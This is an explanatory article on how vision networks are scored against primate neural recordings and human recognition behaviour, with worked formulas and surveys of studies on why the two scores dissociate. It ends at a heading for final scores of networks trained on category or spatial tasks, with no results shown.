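# Neural and behavioural alignment in vision models, and what their dissociation says about training objectives

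## How vision models are scored against neurons and against behaviour

An artificial vision network is a program that turns the pixels of an image into a judgement about it, such as the name of the object shown. Neuroscientists treat some of these networks as models of the primate visual system and test them in two ways. Neural alignment is the degree to which a network's internal activity matches recorded brain activity. Behavioural alignment is the degree to which its choices, errors or similarity judgements match those of monkeys or people. Both scores depend a good deal on the measure researchers choose. The two often rise together, but they can diverge, and one possible reason is the task on which the network was trained.

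### The ventral stream and the networks that model it

Recognising an object at a glance depends on the ventral stream, a chain of areas in the primate brain that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT (inferior temporal cortex). V1 neurons respond to edges, while IT neurons respond to much more complex patterns. A linear classifier can identify an object from the firing rates of IT neurons despite large changes in the object's position, size and pose. V4 supplies most of IT's input, and its neurons support recognition about as well as IT's when the views of an object vary little, but much worse when they vary a lot.

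A deep network has a loosely similar layout. Its units form layers, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below and passes the result through a threshold. In a convolutional network, the same small filters apply at every position in the image, and later layers pool over neighbouring positions. Training adjusts the weights to improve some quantity, called the training objective. For most networks that neuroscientists have tested, the objective is how well the network names photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 categories.

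Earlier attempts to model IT by fitting each neuron's responses directly had limited success. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) instead built networks to recognise objects and then tested whether they resembled IT. They recorded from 168 sites in the IT of two macaques while the animals viewed 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They then generated thousands of small convolutional networks, some at random, some selected for categorising well and some for predicting IT well. Networks that categorised better also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those selected for categorisation. The best categorisers predicted IT as well as the networks selected to predict it, but those networks did not categorise as well as the best categorisers.

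A larger four-layer network, which they found by a search on different objects and backgrounds, accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly double the figure for the best earlier models. Its third layer accounted for 51.7% in V4. The network was built without neural data, which were used only at the last step, to fit a linear weighting of its units to each site.

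This result made object recognition the leading candidate for what shapes IT. But Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical observer that knew every image's category, and it predicted IT significantly less well than the network did, so IT neurons signal much besides category. They concluded that the objective and the layered architecture work together and that neither is enough alone. The experiment also did not compare categorisation with a rival objective, such as judging distance. It showed that selecting networks for recognition works better than selecting them at random, so another demanding visual task might have done as well.

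### Brain-Score

These comparisons were hard to repeat at first because each laboratory used its own recordings and analysis. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) put several of them on one public platform as benchmarks. Each benchmark combines a set of experimental data with a fixed rule for comparing a model to it. The first version had three benchmarks (V4, IT and human recognition behaviour) and ranked models by their unweighted average score.

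A computer vision network has no predefined V4 or IT, so someone has to specify which part of it stands for which brain area. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) requires this of every model to be scored. The model must also accept the images that the animals saw, at a stated size in degrees of visual angle, and be able to attempt the behavioural tasks. These requirements make the models falsifiable, because without them a poor match could always be blamed on the wrong layer or the wrong image size.

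The platform has since grown to dozens of datasets, according to MIT's *Brain-Score* page, and now covers language as well as vision. Anyone can run a limited set of public benchmarks on their own machine, but modellers have to submit their models through the website for the rest, according to Brain-Score's code page. Many later studies, including large ones, use only the public set.

### The neural score, step by step

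The usual neural score is neural predictivity, which measures how accurately a linear map from model units predicts neural responses to images not used to fit the map. For V4 and IT, the public benchmarks use 2,560 grey-scale images of 64 objects in eight categories, each pasted at a random position, size and pose onto a natural background. Two macaques watched passively as each image appeared about 50 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. The recordings cover 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, and a site's response to an image is its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appears. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) describes the benchmarks for the two earlier areas, which use 315 images of textures and recordings from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2.

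The experimenter then runs the same images through the network and records the activity of every unit in several layers. Each layer is compared with each brain area, and the layer that fits best serves as the model's V4 or IT. The chosen layers tend to follow the anatomical order of the areas. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* examines a network in which layers in the first half fitted V4 better and layers in the second half fitted IT better. Choosing a layer on the same data used for scoring could inflate the model's score. Gokce and Schrimpf checked for this by rescoring their models on Brain-Score's private data, and the two sets of results correlated almost perfectly.

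Next comes the map. For one neuron, let y be the list of its responses to the images, and let X be a table with one row per image and one column per model unit. The fit looks for weights w such that

y = Xw + ε

where ε is noise. A layer can have many thousands of units and there are only some two thousand images to fit on, so ordinary regression would be unstable. Schrimpf and colleagues first compressed each layer to 1,000 dimensions and then used partial least squares, a form of regression that works through a small number of combined variables, here 25. Other laboratories prefer ridge regression, which penalises large weights; it is the default in Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari (2026), in *BBScore*, a newer benchmarking framework from Stanford.

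The fit uses only some of the images, 90% of them in Gokce and Schrimpf's procedure. The weights then yield predictions y′ for the remaining 10%, and the score for that neuron is the Pearson correlation between prediction and measurement:

r = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(y′ᵢ − ȳ′) / √[Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σ(y′ᵢ − ȳ′)²]

The sums run over the held-out images, and a bar over a variable denotes its mean. The procedure is repeated with ten different splits, and an area's score is the median over its neurons, averaged over the splits.

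The last step is a correction for noise. A neuron's response to the same image varies between presentations, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. To estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score the data allow, Schrimpf and colleagues split the repeated presentations into two halves and correlated them, with a standard adjustment for the smaller amount of data in each half. They obtained .892 for V4 and .817 for IT. These ceilings are generous because they reflect only how consistently each neuron responds. Two monkeys are too few to estimate how well a general model of the species could predict one animal's responses.

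Papers apply the ceiling correction differently, so comparing their figures can mislead. DenseNet-169, the top network for IT in the 2018 ranking, had a raw correlation of .606. Dividing that by the ceiling gives .74, and squaring the result gives .55, the share of explainable variance. Yamins and colleagues reported a share of variance, the 2018 ranking lists raw correlations, and the worked example on Brain-Score's code page (raw value 0.225, ceiling 0.816, final score 0.076) fits the squared ratio. Scores can safely be compared between models within one study, but often not between studies.

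### The behavioural score, step by step

To measure behavioural alignment, Brain-Score adopted i2n, a score that compares patterns of difficulty. Accuracy would be a poor measure, because two observers can both be right 80% of the time and fail on entirely different images. *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) introduced the score, using a simple task for people and monkeys. In each trial, the subject sees an image for 100 milliseconds, then picks between two pictures, one of the object just shown and one of a different object, the distractor. The 24 objects make 276 possible pairs, which are mixed together from trial to trial. The study gathered 927,296 trials from 1,472 people online and 836,117 from five macaques, which used touchscreens in their home cages and worked for juice.

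A network cannot touch a screen, and its output units rarely correspond to the 24 objects. The experimenter therefore takes the activity of its penultimate layer, the last one before the output units, and trains a logistic classifier on it to name the 24 objects. In the Brain-Score version the classifier learns from 2,160 labelled images and the test uses 240 others, ten per object. For each test image it gives 24 probabilities. If the image shows a dog and the distractor is a bear, the model's rate of correct choice is

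p(dog) / [p(dog) + p(bear)]

Because the classifier supplies the object names, this method works for any network, including one that never learned a category. The score therefore reflects both the network's features and the added classifier.

The rates of correct choice then become values of d′, a measure of sensitivity that discounts a general preference for one answer:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

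Here Z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. The hit rate is how often the observer picks "dog" for this dog image when a bear is the alternative, and the false-alarm rate is how often the observer picks "dog" when the image shows a bear. The result is a table with 240 rows for images and 24 columns for distractors. The experimenter then normalises the table (the "n" in i2n) by subtracting from each cell the average over all images of the same object against the same distractor. Dogs may be harder to tell from bears than from zebras, and without this step a model could get a high correlation by capturing that alone. The subtraction leaves only the differences between images of the same object, such as one dog picture and another. In the human data, these differences make up 58% of the variance at this level of detail.

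The score is the correlation ρ between the model's table and the human one, adjusted for the reliability of both:

ρ̃(m, h) = ρ(m, h) / √[ρ(m, m) · ρ(h, h)]

where ρ(m, m) and ρ(h, h) are the correlations between two halves of the model's own trials and of the human trials. An exact replica of the pooled human would be expected to score 1. A network that was right every time would not, since people make mistakes and the score rewards making the same ones.

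### Monkeys, people and networks on the same images

Rajalingham and colleagues computed four such patterns, from coarse to fine, for monkeys, a separate group of five people, and well-known networks trained on ImageNet. They then measured how closely each pattern agreed with the one from pooled human data, adjusting for noise. Inception-v3 was the most human-like network they tested.

| Pattern compared | Separate group of people | Monkeys | Networks |
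|---|---|---|---|
| Each object against all others | 0.97 | 0.90 | within or very near the primate range |
| Each pair of objects | 0.94 | 0.77 | above 0.8 |
| Each image against all distractors, object averages removed | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 (Inception-v3) |
| Each image against each distractor, object averages removed (i2n) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 (Inception-v3) |

The usual benchmark here is the monkey, which has a visual system similar to ours but no human upbringing. At the coarse level of object pairs, the networks' behaviour was at least as human-like as the monkeys'. For example, the networks confuse camels with dogs, as primates do. At the finer level of single images, the networks were much less human-like than the monkeys, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

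Simple changes to Inception-v3 did not significantly improve its image-level match. The experimenters gave the network an input sampled as a retina would sample it, changed the classifier, gave the classifier more examples, and retrained the network on synthetic images made in the same way as the test images. Training only on the synthetic images made the match worse. The gap also remained when they pooled several copies of the network to imitate a population of subjects.

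The errors that remained after the human pattern was regressed out were systematic. Copies of Inception-v3 with different starting weights shared 79% of the explainable variance in these errors, and networks with other architectures shared 70% with it. Adding synthetic images to the training of the same architecture lowered the figure to 57%. Monkeys shared 39%. Changing the training therefore altered the errors more than changing the architecture did. This is a reason to look to training for the cause of the gap, but a modest one, because the objective was object naming throughout and only the training images differed.

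Primate behaviour is close to a single target on i2n-style tasks. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports image-by-image correlations with humans of 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets, which are much smaller monkeys. This supports Brain-Score's practice of pairing macaque neurons with human choices. The species differ more on broader tasks. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which monkeys learned to sort scenes into indoor and outdoor but could not generalise a distinction between Eastern and Western cultural objects that people generalise well. Across all the tasks, monkeys most resembled networks trained on images alone, while people were closer to networks trained to match images with language.

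### Four other measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by whether they treat the same pairs of images as similar. The experimenter builds a dissimilarity matrix for each system, with one entry per pair of images, and then correlates the two matrices. Each entry is commonly 1 minus the correlation between the activity patterns for the two images. RSA doesn't require matching neurons to model units or fitting a model to the neurons, but some studies fit one first. Yamins and colleagues built their network's matrix from the IT responses it predicted through a linear map, and found that the matrix's similarity to the measured IT matrix was close to the noise ceiling. This is an easier test than comparing the raw network with IT, because the map reweights the network's units to fit the neurons.

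Centred kernel alignment (CKA) was devised for comparing layers of networks and also serves for comparing a layer with a brain area. Take a table X of model activity and a table Y of neural activity, with images as rows, and subtract from every column its mean. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if one rotates either set of activity or multiplies all of it by a constant. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, and here it parts company with neural predictivity. A regression can find a faint signal in a layer and amplify it until it matches a neuron. In CKA a faint signal stays faint, and the directions in which activity varies most dominate the result.

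Error consistency is a behavioural measure that needs only a record of right and wrong answers. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, describe it as a test of whether people and machines make mistakes on the same images. Two accurate observers will agree on most images by luck, so the measure takes out the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

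κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two observers who are each right 80% of the time, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. κ is then 0.5 if they agree on 84% of images, and 0 if they agree on 68%.

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the others. There is no right answer, but choices over many such triplets show which things people perceive as similar. For a network, the experimenter computes the similarity of each pair from the activity of one layer, commonly the penultimate, and takes the image outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. The score is the share of triplets on which that choice matches the person's. Random guessing scores one third, and the highest achievable score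 is below 1 because people disagree with each other. Ahlert and colleagues class this as a behavioural measure, along with error consistency, but it concerns how people organise concepts more than their ability to name an object seen for a tenth of a second.

### How two models can tie on neurons and part on errors

An invented example shows how the two kinds of score can diverge. The test set has four images, two of dogs and two of bears, and the one recorded neuron responds more strongly the larger the object appears. Models A and B have two units each. Unit 1 is the same in both models and also tracks apparent size. Unit 2 differs between the models and represents evidence for dog (positive) or bear (negative).

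| Image | Neuron | Unit 1 (A and B) | Unit 2 in A | Unit 2 in B | People correct | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Dog 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Bear 1 | 6 | 3 | −0.85 | −2.2 | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Bear 2 | 4 | 2 | −2.2 | −0.85 | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Suppose the linear map and the classifier were both fitted on other images. The linear map gives unit 1 a weight of 2 and unit 2 a weight of 0, so both vision models predict the neuron exactly, with a correlation of 1. The classifier uses only unit 2, because size doesn't indicate whether an animal is a dog. It converts the unit's value u into a probability of "dog" with the logistic formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which gives the percentages in the last two columns.

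People and both models average 75% on dogs and 80% on bears, so all three look alike at the level of objects. Subtracting those averages, as i2n does, leaves +15, −15, −10 and +10 for people. This example uses percentages instead of d′ to keep the arithmetic short. Model A has the same four values as people, so its correlation with them is 1, while Model B has −15, +15, +10 and −10, which gives a correlation of −1.

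Both calculations are correct. The regression can use whichever units best predict the neuron and ignore the rest, while the classifier uses whichever units separate the categories, and in this example the two share no units. More neurons would help distinguish the models to the extent that they carried different signals. For a second neuron that followed unit 2 of model A, A would have a correlation of 1 and B, using its own unit 2, only about 0.52. But a benchmark reports the median over many neurons, which would hardly change if most of them resembled the first. Real networks also reach nearly equal neural scores in different ways, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes an additional criterion to tell such models apart.

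If A and B are the same network trained in two different ways, the change in training has left its neural alignment unchanged but moved its behavioural alignment from one end of the range to the other. This is a dissociation, which occurs when a change in training or scale moves one kind of alignment and leaves the other unchanged, or moves the two in opposite directions.

Real networks show a similar but less tidy pattern. In the 2018 ranking by Schrimpf and colleagues, the early network AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-101 have nearly equal IT scores (.589 and .585), but their behavioural scores are .245 and .389. Both networks learned to name ImageNet photographs, so the training objective cannot explain the difference. They do differ in depth, design and how accurately they name objects (57.7% for AlexNet and 77% for ResNet-101). To attribute such a gap to the training objective, an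 experimenter has to hold the architecture and the images fixed and change only what the network learns to report.

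## How far the two scores agree across existing models

The easiest way to test whether neural and behavioural alignment go together is to score existing networks on both and correlate the scores. If the correlation were close to 1, a network that predicted IT well could be expected to make primate-like errors too, and it would hardly matter which score a laboratory reported. Published surveys report correlations ranging from slightly negative to clearly positive. Much of the disagreement comes from which networks they include and what they count as behaviour.

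### Correlations on the Brain-Score leaderboard

Ahlert and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2024. They used models' published Brain-Score results to calculate the rank correlation between pairs of metrics, which measures how similarly they rank the models. For the 80 models with scores on all 69 metrics considered, the average correlation was 0.198. Some neural metrics correlated negatively with behavioural ones.

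That average covers all pairs of metrics, including those where both are neural or both are behavioural, so it doesn't directly measure how well neural scores agree with behavioural scores. The behavioural metrics agreed strongly with each other, especially the many that use the same set of human responses to distorted photographs. The neural metrics agreed less with each other, although those for V4 and for IT were more consistent within their own area than with other metrics. A low average therefore reflects disagreement among the neural metrics as well as between neural and behavioural ones.

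For 42 of the models, Ahlert and colleagues added two behavioural measures from outside the platform. One was the odd-one-out task. The other compared the image regions that influence a network's decision with those that people consider important for recognising an object, collected through an online game called ClickMe. Odd-one-out scores correlated more with V1 metrics than with IT metrics or the other behavioural scores. ClickMe scores did not correlate significantly with anything. But 25 of the 42 models were variants of just three designs, and even with 42 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5.

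Other work gives some support to the link between V1 and behaviour. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) cites several studies in which networks with more V1-like early stages behaved more like people, and notes that it is unknown whether the same holds for deeper areas. The paper tests this by training a separate classifier on each stage of a model whose stages are designed to correspond to visual areas. The classifier on the V2-like stage generalised best to distorted images and best matched human choices. If that result holds more widely, IT may not be the area whose neural score is most informative about behaviour.

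Ahlert and colleagues also found that the overall Brain-Score, the mean of a model's neural and behavioural averages, mostly reflects behaviour. Behavioural scores explained 95.25% of its variance and neural scores 33.33%, which add up to more than 100% because the two are correlated. If the overall score is a plain mean, these percentages imply that behavioural averages varied nearly four times as widely as neural ones, and that the two had a correlation of about 0.39. Missing results may have inflated that correlation, because a model with many gaps can have low averages for both. Most models had scores on either 50, 33, 30 or 5 benchmarks. Among models with the same number of scores, behaviour explained even more of the variance.

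With such unequal spreads, a model can reach the top of the table on its behavioural scores alone. The two highest-ranked models, a convolutional vision transformer and a variant of the network ResNeXt, ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores. Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the metrics. Rescaling every metric to the same spread before averaging changed the order little, giving a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original. Averaging each model's ranks changed it much more, and the correlation fell to 0.47. A claim that some property of networks correlates with a high Brain-Score could therefore depend on the averaging rule.

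Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks* page still ranks models by their average over all benchmarks, on the grounds that the best model should explain all the neural and behavioural data. But the number of benchmarks has grown from the 51 that Ahlert and colleagues counted to more than 100, according to Good First Issue's *brain-score repositories*, a listing of open-source code last updated in June 2026. Ahlert and colleagues' percentages describe the 2024 leaderboard, and the balance between neural and behavioural data may be different now.

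### Object recognition accuracy and IT prediction

Yamins and colleagues showed that networks better at categorising also predicted IT better, which made it seem likely that progress in computer vision would keep producing better models of IT. In 2018, however, Schrimpf and colleagues found that the relation between ImageNet accuracy and Brain-Score weakened above about 70% accuracy, and that some small networks were more brain-like than many of the most accurate ones.

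Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, argued that the relation had since reversed. They first compared 104 Brain-Score models on three sets of IT recordings and found that the most accurate networks no longer predicted IT best. Those recordings used grey-scale pictures, whereas networks learn from colour photographs, so the newer networks might simply have been at a disadvantage.

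Linsley and colleagues therefore turned to recordings made with colour photographs similar to ImageNet's. Electrodes in two monkeys recorded from 95 neurons in parts of IT that respond strongly to faces, though these neurons also responded to other objects. Each monkey saw 14 photographs, shifted between presentations so that different parts of each one fell where the neurons were sensitive. This gave a map of how strongly each part drove each neuron. The researchers then tested how well 135 networks predicted the maps for photographs left out of the fit.

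Again, the most accurate networks were not the best predictors. ConvNeXt-tiny, a small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses as well as a very large ResNet with 84.9%. Training on more images, without labels, or for resistance to deliberate distortions made no difference. The maps may explain why: the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background, whereas the neurons responded to faces, objects and things associated with faces. Only networks trained with the neural harmonizer, a method that teaches them to rely on the regions people find important, avoided the trade-off.

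The paper's title overstates this evidence. Linsley and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a frontier, a line through the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and IT prediction. Such a line slopes downwards whatever the data, so its slope is not evidence of decline. The relevant evidence is that highly accurate models predicted IT no better than much less accurate ones, and often worse. The new recordings are also limited to 28 photographs and to neurons chosen for their response to faces.

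In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the argument to hundreds of networks from a public library and to one behavioural dataset. For the standard Brain-Score recordings, they placed the turning point at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, where the best models explained roughly half of the neural variance. For the colour-photograph recordings, they measured accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet on which five people had also been tested. On this test, 111 networks (30%) performed at the human level and four exceeded it. One of those four, the 2023 network EVA-02, predicted IT about as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed for phones.

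Behavioural alignment, measured as agreement between network maps and the human ClickMe maps, rose with accuracy up to a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberate distortions, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. It fell steeply among more accurate networks. In this survey, neural and behavioural alignment therefore both rose and then fell as accuracy increased.

However, these maps measure something different from Brain-Score's i2n. They show which parts of an image matter to an observer, but not which images the observer gets wrong. Linsley and colleagues also cite repeated findings that networks' choices, and even their patterns of errors, have become more human-like as accuracy has risen. A recent network can thus make more human-like mistakes than its predecessors while relying on less human-like evidence, such as a watermark or background texture. Whether its behavioural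 alignment has fallen along with its neural alignment or diverged from it depends on whether one measures its mistakes or the evidence it relies on.

Results also vary with the neural data. Torres Diaz and Alvarez (2025), in *Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects*, compared AlexNet, which dates from 2012, with the models that have the highest neural scores on Brain-Score. They used brain scans of ten people viewing 72 inanimate objects, and RSA without any fitted weights. None of the newer models matched any of three visual regions better than AlexNet, and most did significantly worse. AlexNet had no such advantage in earlier work on a larger set of scans that covered living things as well as objects. Torres Diaz and Alvarez suggest two explanations: Brain-Score uses regression to reweight a model's units, while RSA does not, and a set without animals tests finer distinctions. Either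 way, a model's neural rank on one benchmark poorly predicts its neural rank on another, so it shouldn't be expected to predict behaviour well.

### Properties that go with both scores

Other surveys examine what well-matched models have in common, and here the neural and behavioural results agree. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for features that many networks learn independently. They showed 162 networks the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activity of the penultimate layer. For each network they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs and broke the resulting table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and the photographs with the largest weights show what the dimension represents. For example,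 one dimension might represent food and another red things.

Mahner and colleagues then matched the dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its counterparts, corrected for chance agreement. Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54 across the 8,100 dimensions. Human raters found 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most of the latter grouped photographs by the kind of thing they showed, sometimes combined with visual appearance.

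Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted IT recordings from two macaques (a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks) and agreed better with people's choices on the odd-one-out task (a correlation of 0.76). When Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half, the more universal half predicted IT better. It also predicted 42% of human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Universality was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.04 among the 101 networks with a known figure) and to the number of parameters, so neither can explain why universality goes with both kinds of alignment.

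The correlations of 0.74 and 0.76 with universality rule out a negative relation between IT prediction and human-like judgement in this set of networks, but the relation could still be fairly weak. The correlation between the two could be anything from about 0.13 to nearly 1, and would be 0.56 if universality were all that connected them. The behavioural score is also based on judgements about which objects belong together. A network whose dimensions correspond to kinds of object has an obvious advantage on that task, but it may still fail on different images from the ones people fail on. Mahner and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that both correlations with universality persisted after they allowed for how closely each network's dimensions followed object categories.

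A second shared property is factorisation, which concerns how a network stores information about a scene besides the identity of the object. Suppose that turning an object changes the activity of a layer. A network can achieve invariance, which means that turning the object hardly changes the activity at all. Or it can let the activity change, but only in directions that the object's identity, the background and the lighting do not use. This is factorisation, and for pose it equals

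1 − (variance due to pose in the directions used by other properties) / (total variance due to pose)

If turning the object produces 10 units of variance and 2 fall in directions that also encode other properties, the factorisation is 0.8. One linear classifier can then identify the object, and another can determine its pose. Recordings from macaques show more factorisation in IT than in V4. Rotating the IT data so that identity and the other properties overlap, while keeping the amount of variation the same, makes the objects much harder to identify.

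The test for networks uses 100 scenes, varying the object's pose, the camera's viewpoint, the background or the lighting while keeping the rest fixed. Across 12 datasets from macaques and people, covering V4, higher visual cortex and recognition behaviour, networks that factorised these properties more strongly tended to match the data better. The behavioural datasets included the image-by-distractor patterns on which i2n is based. Invariance to background and lighting was also associated with better matches, but invariance to pose and viewpoint was not. The relation held when only ResNet-50 networks were compared and when RSA replaced regression.

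On several neural datasets, the match levels off or falls as networks classify better, but this pattern disappears when one predicts the match from both classification and pose factorisation. A network can classify objects equally well by discarding their pose or by keeping it separate from identity, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which kind of representation it has. The 12 datasets aren't fully independent, because all four behavioural ones come from experiments by Rajalingham and colleagues. As with universality, each score correlates with factorisation, but this doesn't show how closely the two scores correlate with each other.

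### What correlations across models can hide

A low correlation between two scores can arise even when the underlying quantities are closely related. Every score contains some error, since other neurons, images or trials would have given a slightly different figure. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between models. If the errors in the two scores are independent, then

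observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of neural scores × reliability of behavioural scores)

Dividing scores by the noise ceiling doesn't change their correlation, because it rescales every model's score by the same factor. Ahlert and colleagues correlated the scores listed on the platform without correcting for reliability.

A narrow range of scores makes the problem worse. The invented figures below compare a large set of models with a subset whose true neural scores are half as spread out. Spread and error are standard deviations.

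| | All models | Subset with similar neural scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of true neural scores | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Error in neural scores | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Reliability of neural scores | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Spread of true behavioural scores | 0.080 | 0.058 |
| Error in behavioural scores | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Reliability of behavioural scores | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| True correlation | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Observed correlation | 0.51 | 0.20 |

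In the full set, error alone reduces a correlation of 0.80 to 0.51. In the subset, the real differences between models are smaller relative to the same error, so the neural scores are less reliable. The true correlation also falls, because the behavioural differences related to neural scores shrink while the unrelated ones remain. The observed correlation is then 0.20, about the average that Ahlert and colleagues reported, so their result is compatible with either a strong or a weak relation between the two kinds of alignment.

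Neural scores seem to fall in a narrow range. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compared a broad family of vision models with scans of people watching natural videos. It treated two models as equivalent if their scores differed little compared with the variation between viewers, and many quite different models met this standard. Behavioural scores have their own source of error, since a right or wrong answer carries little information. Decision variable correlation, a newer measure, instead compares how strongly each observer leaned towards its answer.

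Noise pulls correlations towards zero, but it can't produce a consistent reversal across hundreds of networks such as the one Linsley and colleagues describe. The choice of models can produce such a reversal. When a set runs from poor networks to good ones, both scores rise with accuracy and so correlate with each other. Among highly accurate networks, error patterns may keep improving while IT prediction stalls or falls, and the correlation can vanish or turn negative. Gokce and Schrimpf found a similar split in networks they trained themselves at different scales, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of which models people published. A wide range of network quality can also exaggerate agreement. The 162 networks Mahner and colleagues surveyed include 25 with unusually low universality, and if these also did badly on IT and on human judgements, they would account for part of both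 correlations.

The main difficulty in isolating the effect of training objectives is that finished models differ in many ways at once. Compared with an older network, a recent one usually has a different architecture, more parameters and more training images, and often a different objective. Linsley and colleagues tried to separate such factors statistically. Among less accurate networks, how well a network predicted IT responses was associated with its ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data. Among more accurate networks, it was associated with none of the design choices they examined, including architecture, depth, size and training data. Every network in their library had also received a final round of training on ImageNet categories, which would make the effect of any earlier objective harder to detect.

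One group within the survey by Mahner and colleagues avoids most of these problems. The 25 networks with low universality share the ResNet-50 architecture and were trained on the same images, but each learned a different task, such as classifying objects, judging distances or removing image noise. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variance in universality among 23 of them. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional tasks, while those trained on the simplest two-dimensional tasks had the least universal. The averages for these types of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole survey. Mahner and colleagues attribute these low values to the narrowness of the training tasks. The objective clearly affected universality in this group, but universality is only an indirect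 sign of how well a network matches neurons or behaviour.

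## A controlled experiment with one network trained on category, distance, position or rotation

Mahner and colleagues used 25 ResNet-50 networks to isolate the effect of the training task, but only on universality. Yudi Xie and colleagues at MIT applied the same kind of control to neural and behavioural alignment. Trafton (2025) reports in *A visual pathway in the brain may do more than recognize objects* that Xie wanted to know whether the ventral stream might be optimised for spatial tasks as well as categorisation. In an experiment published in December 2024, the team trained copies of one network on the same images to report different properties of the object: its category, distance, position or rotation. The networks trained on a spatial task predicted neural responses almost as well as the one trained on categories, but their recognition errors were much less like people's.

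### The images and the networks

The experiment needed images with a known correct answer for every task. Photographs rarely qualify because, although anyone can label a picture "dog" afterwards, usually nobody recorded how far the dog was from the camera. A three-dimensional graphics program requires the object, its distance, its position and its rotation as inputs, so every image it produces comes with all the labels. Distance, position in the image plane and rotation are spatial latents, properties of an object's placement that shape the image but do not appear in it as explicit values.

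Xie and colleagues rendered 1.3 million images from 548 object models in 117 categories, showing objects such as tea kettles and calculators against varied backgrounds. The dataset is about the size of ImageNet's training set but contains far fewer distinct objects. Each category has fewer than five object models on average, which recur thousands of times at different distances and angles. An ImageNet category has about 1,300 photographs, mostly of different individual objects or animals.

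The researchers used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18. Networks of the same design differed only in their output units and training objective. Those trained on position, which the study calls translation, had to report the object's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Some networks learned several properties at once. The researchers then used Brain-Score's public benchmarks to obtain the neural scores and the behavioural score, i2n.

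### How each task was turned into an objective

Training lowers a loss, a number that is larger the worse the network's answers are. The category network outputs a probability for each of the 117 categories, and its loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the network gives to category k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. Only the correct category contributes, so the loss is −log of its probability. For an image of a kettle, the loss is 0.11 if the network gives "kettle" a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if it gives 50%.

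For distance and position, the loss is the mean squared error. If dᵢ is the true distance in image i and d̂ᵢ is the network's estimate, then over N images

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (d̂ᵢ − dᵢ)²

The position loss does the same for two coordinates. Rotation needs an extra step because angles wrap around. An object turned by 359° looks almost the same as one turned by 1°, but the squared difference between those numbers is enormous. The network therefore estimates the sine and cosine of each angle θ, and the loss for one image is

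L = (ŝ − sin θ)² + (ĉ − cos θ)²

where ŝ and ĉ are the two estimates. Answering 359° when the truth is 1° now costs about 0.001, while pointing in exactly the opposite direction costs 4.

None of the spatial losses includes a term for what the object is. Any resemblance between these networks and primate recognition must therefore come from the images, the architecture or whatever the spatial task indirectly requires.

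### Final scores

The ResNet-50 results include two networks for reference, one with its initial random weights and one trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The neural mean is the average of the scores for areas along the ventral stream.

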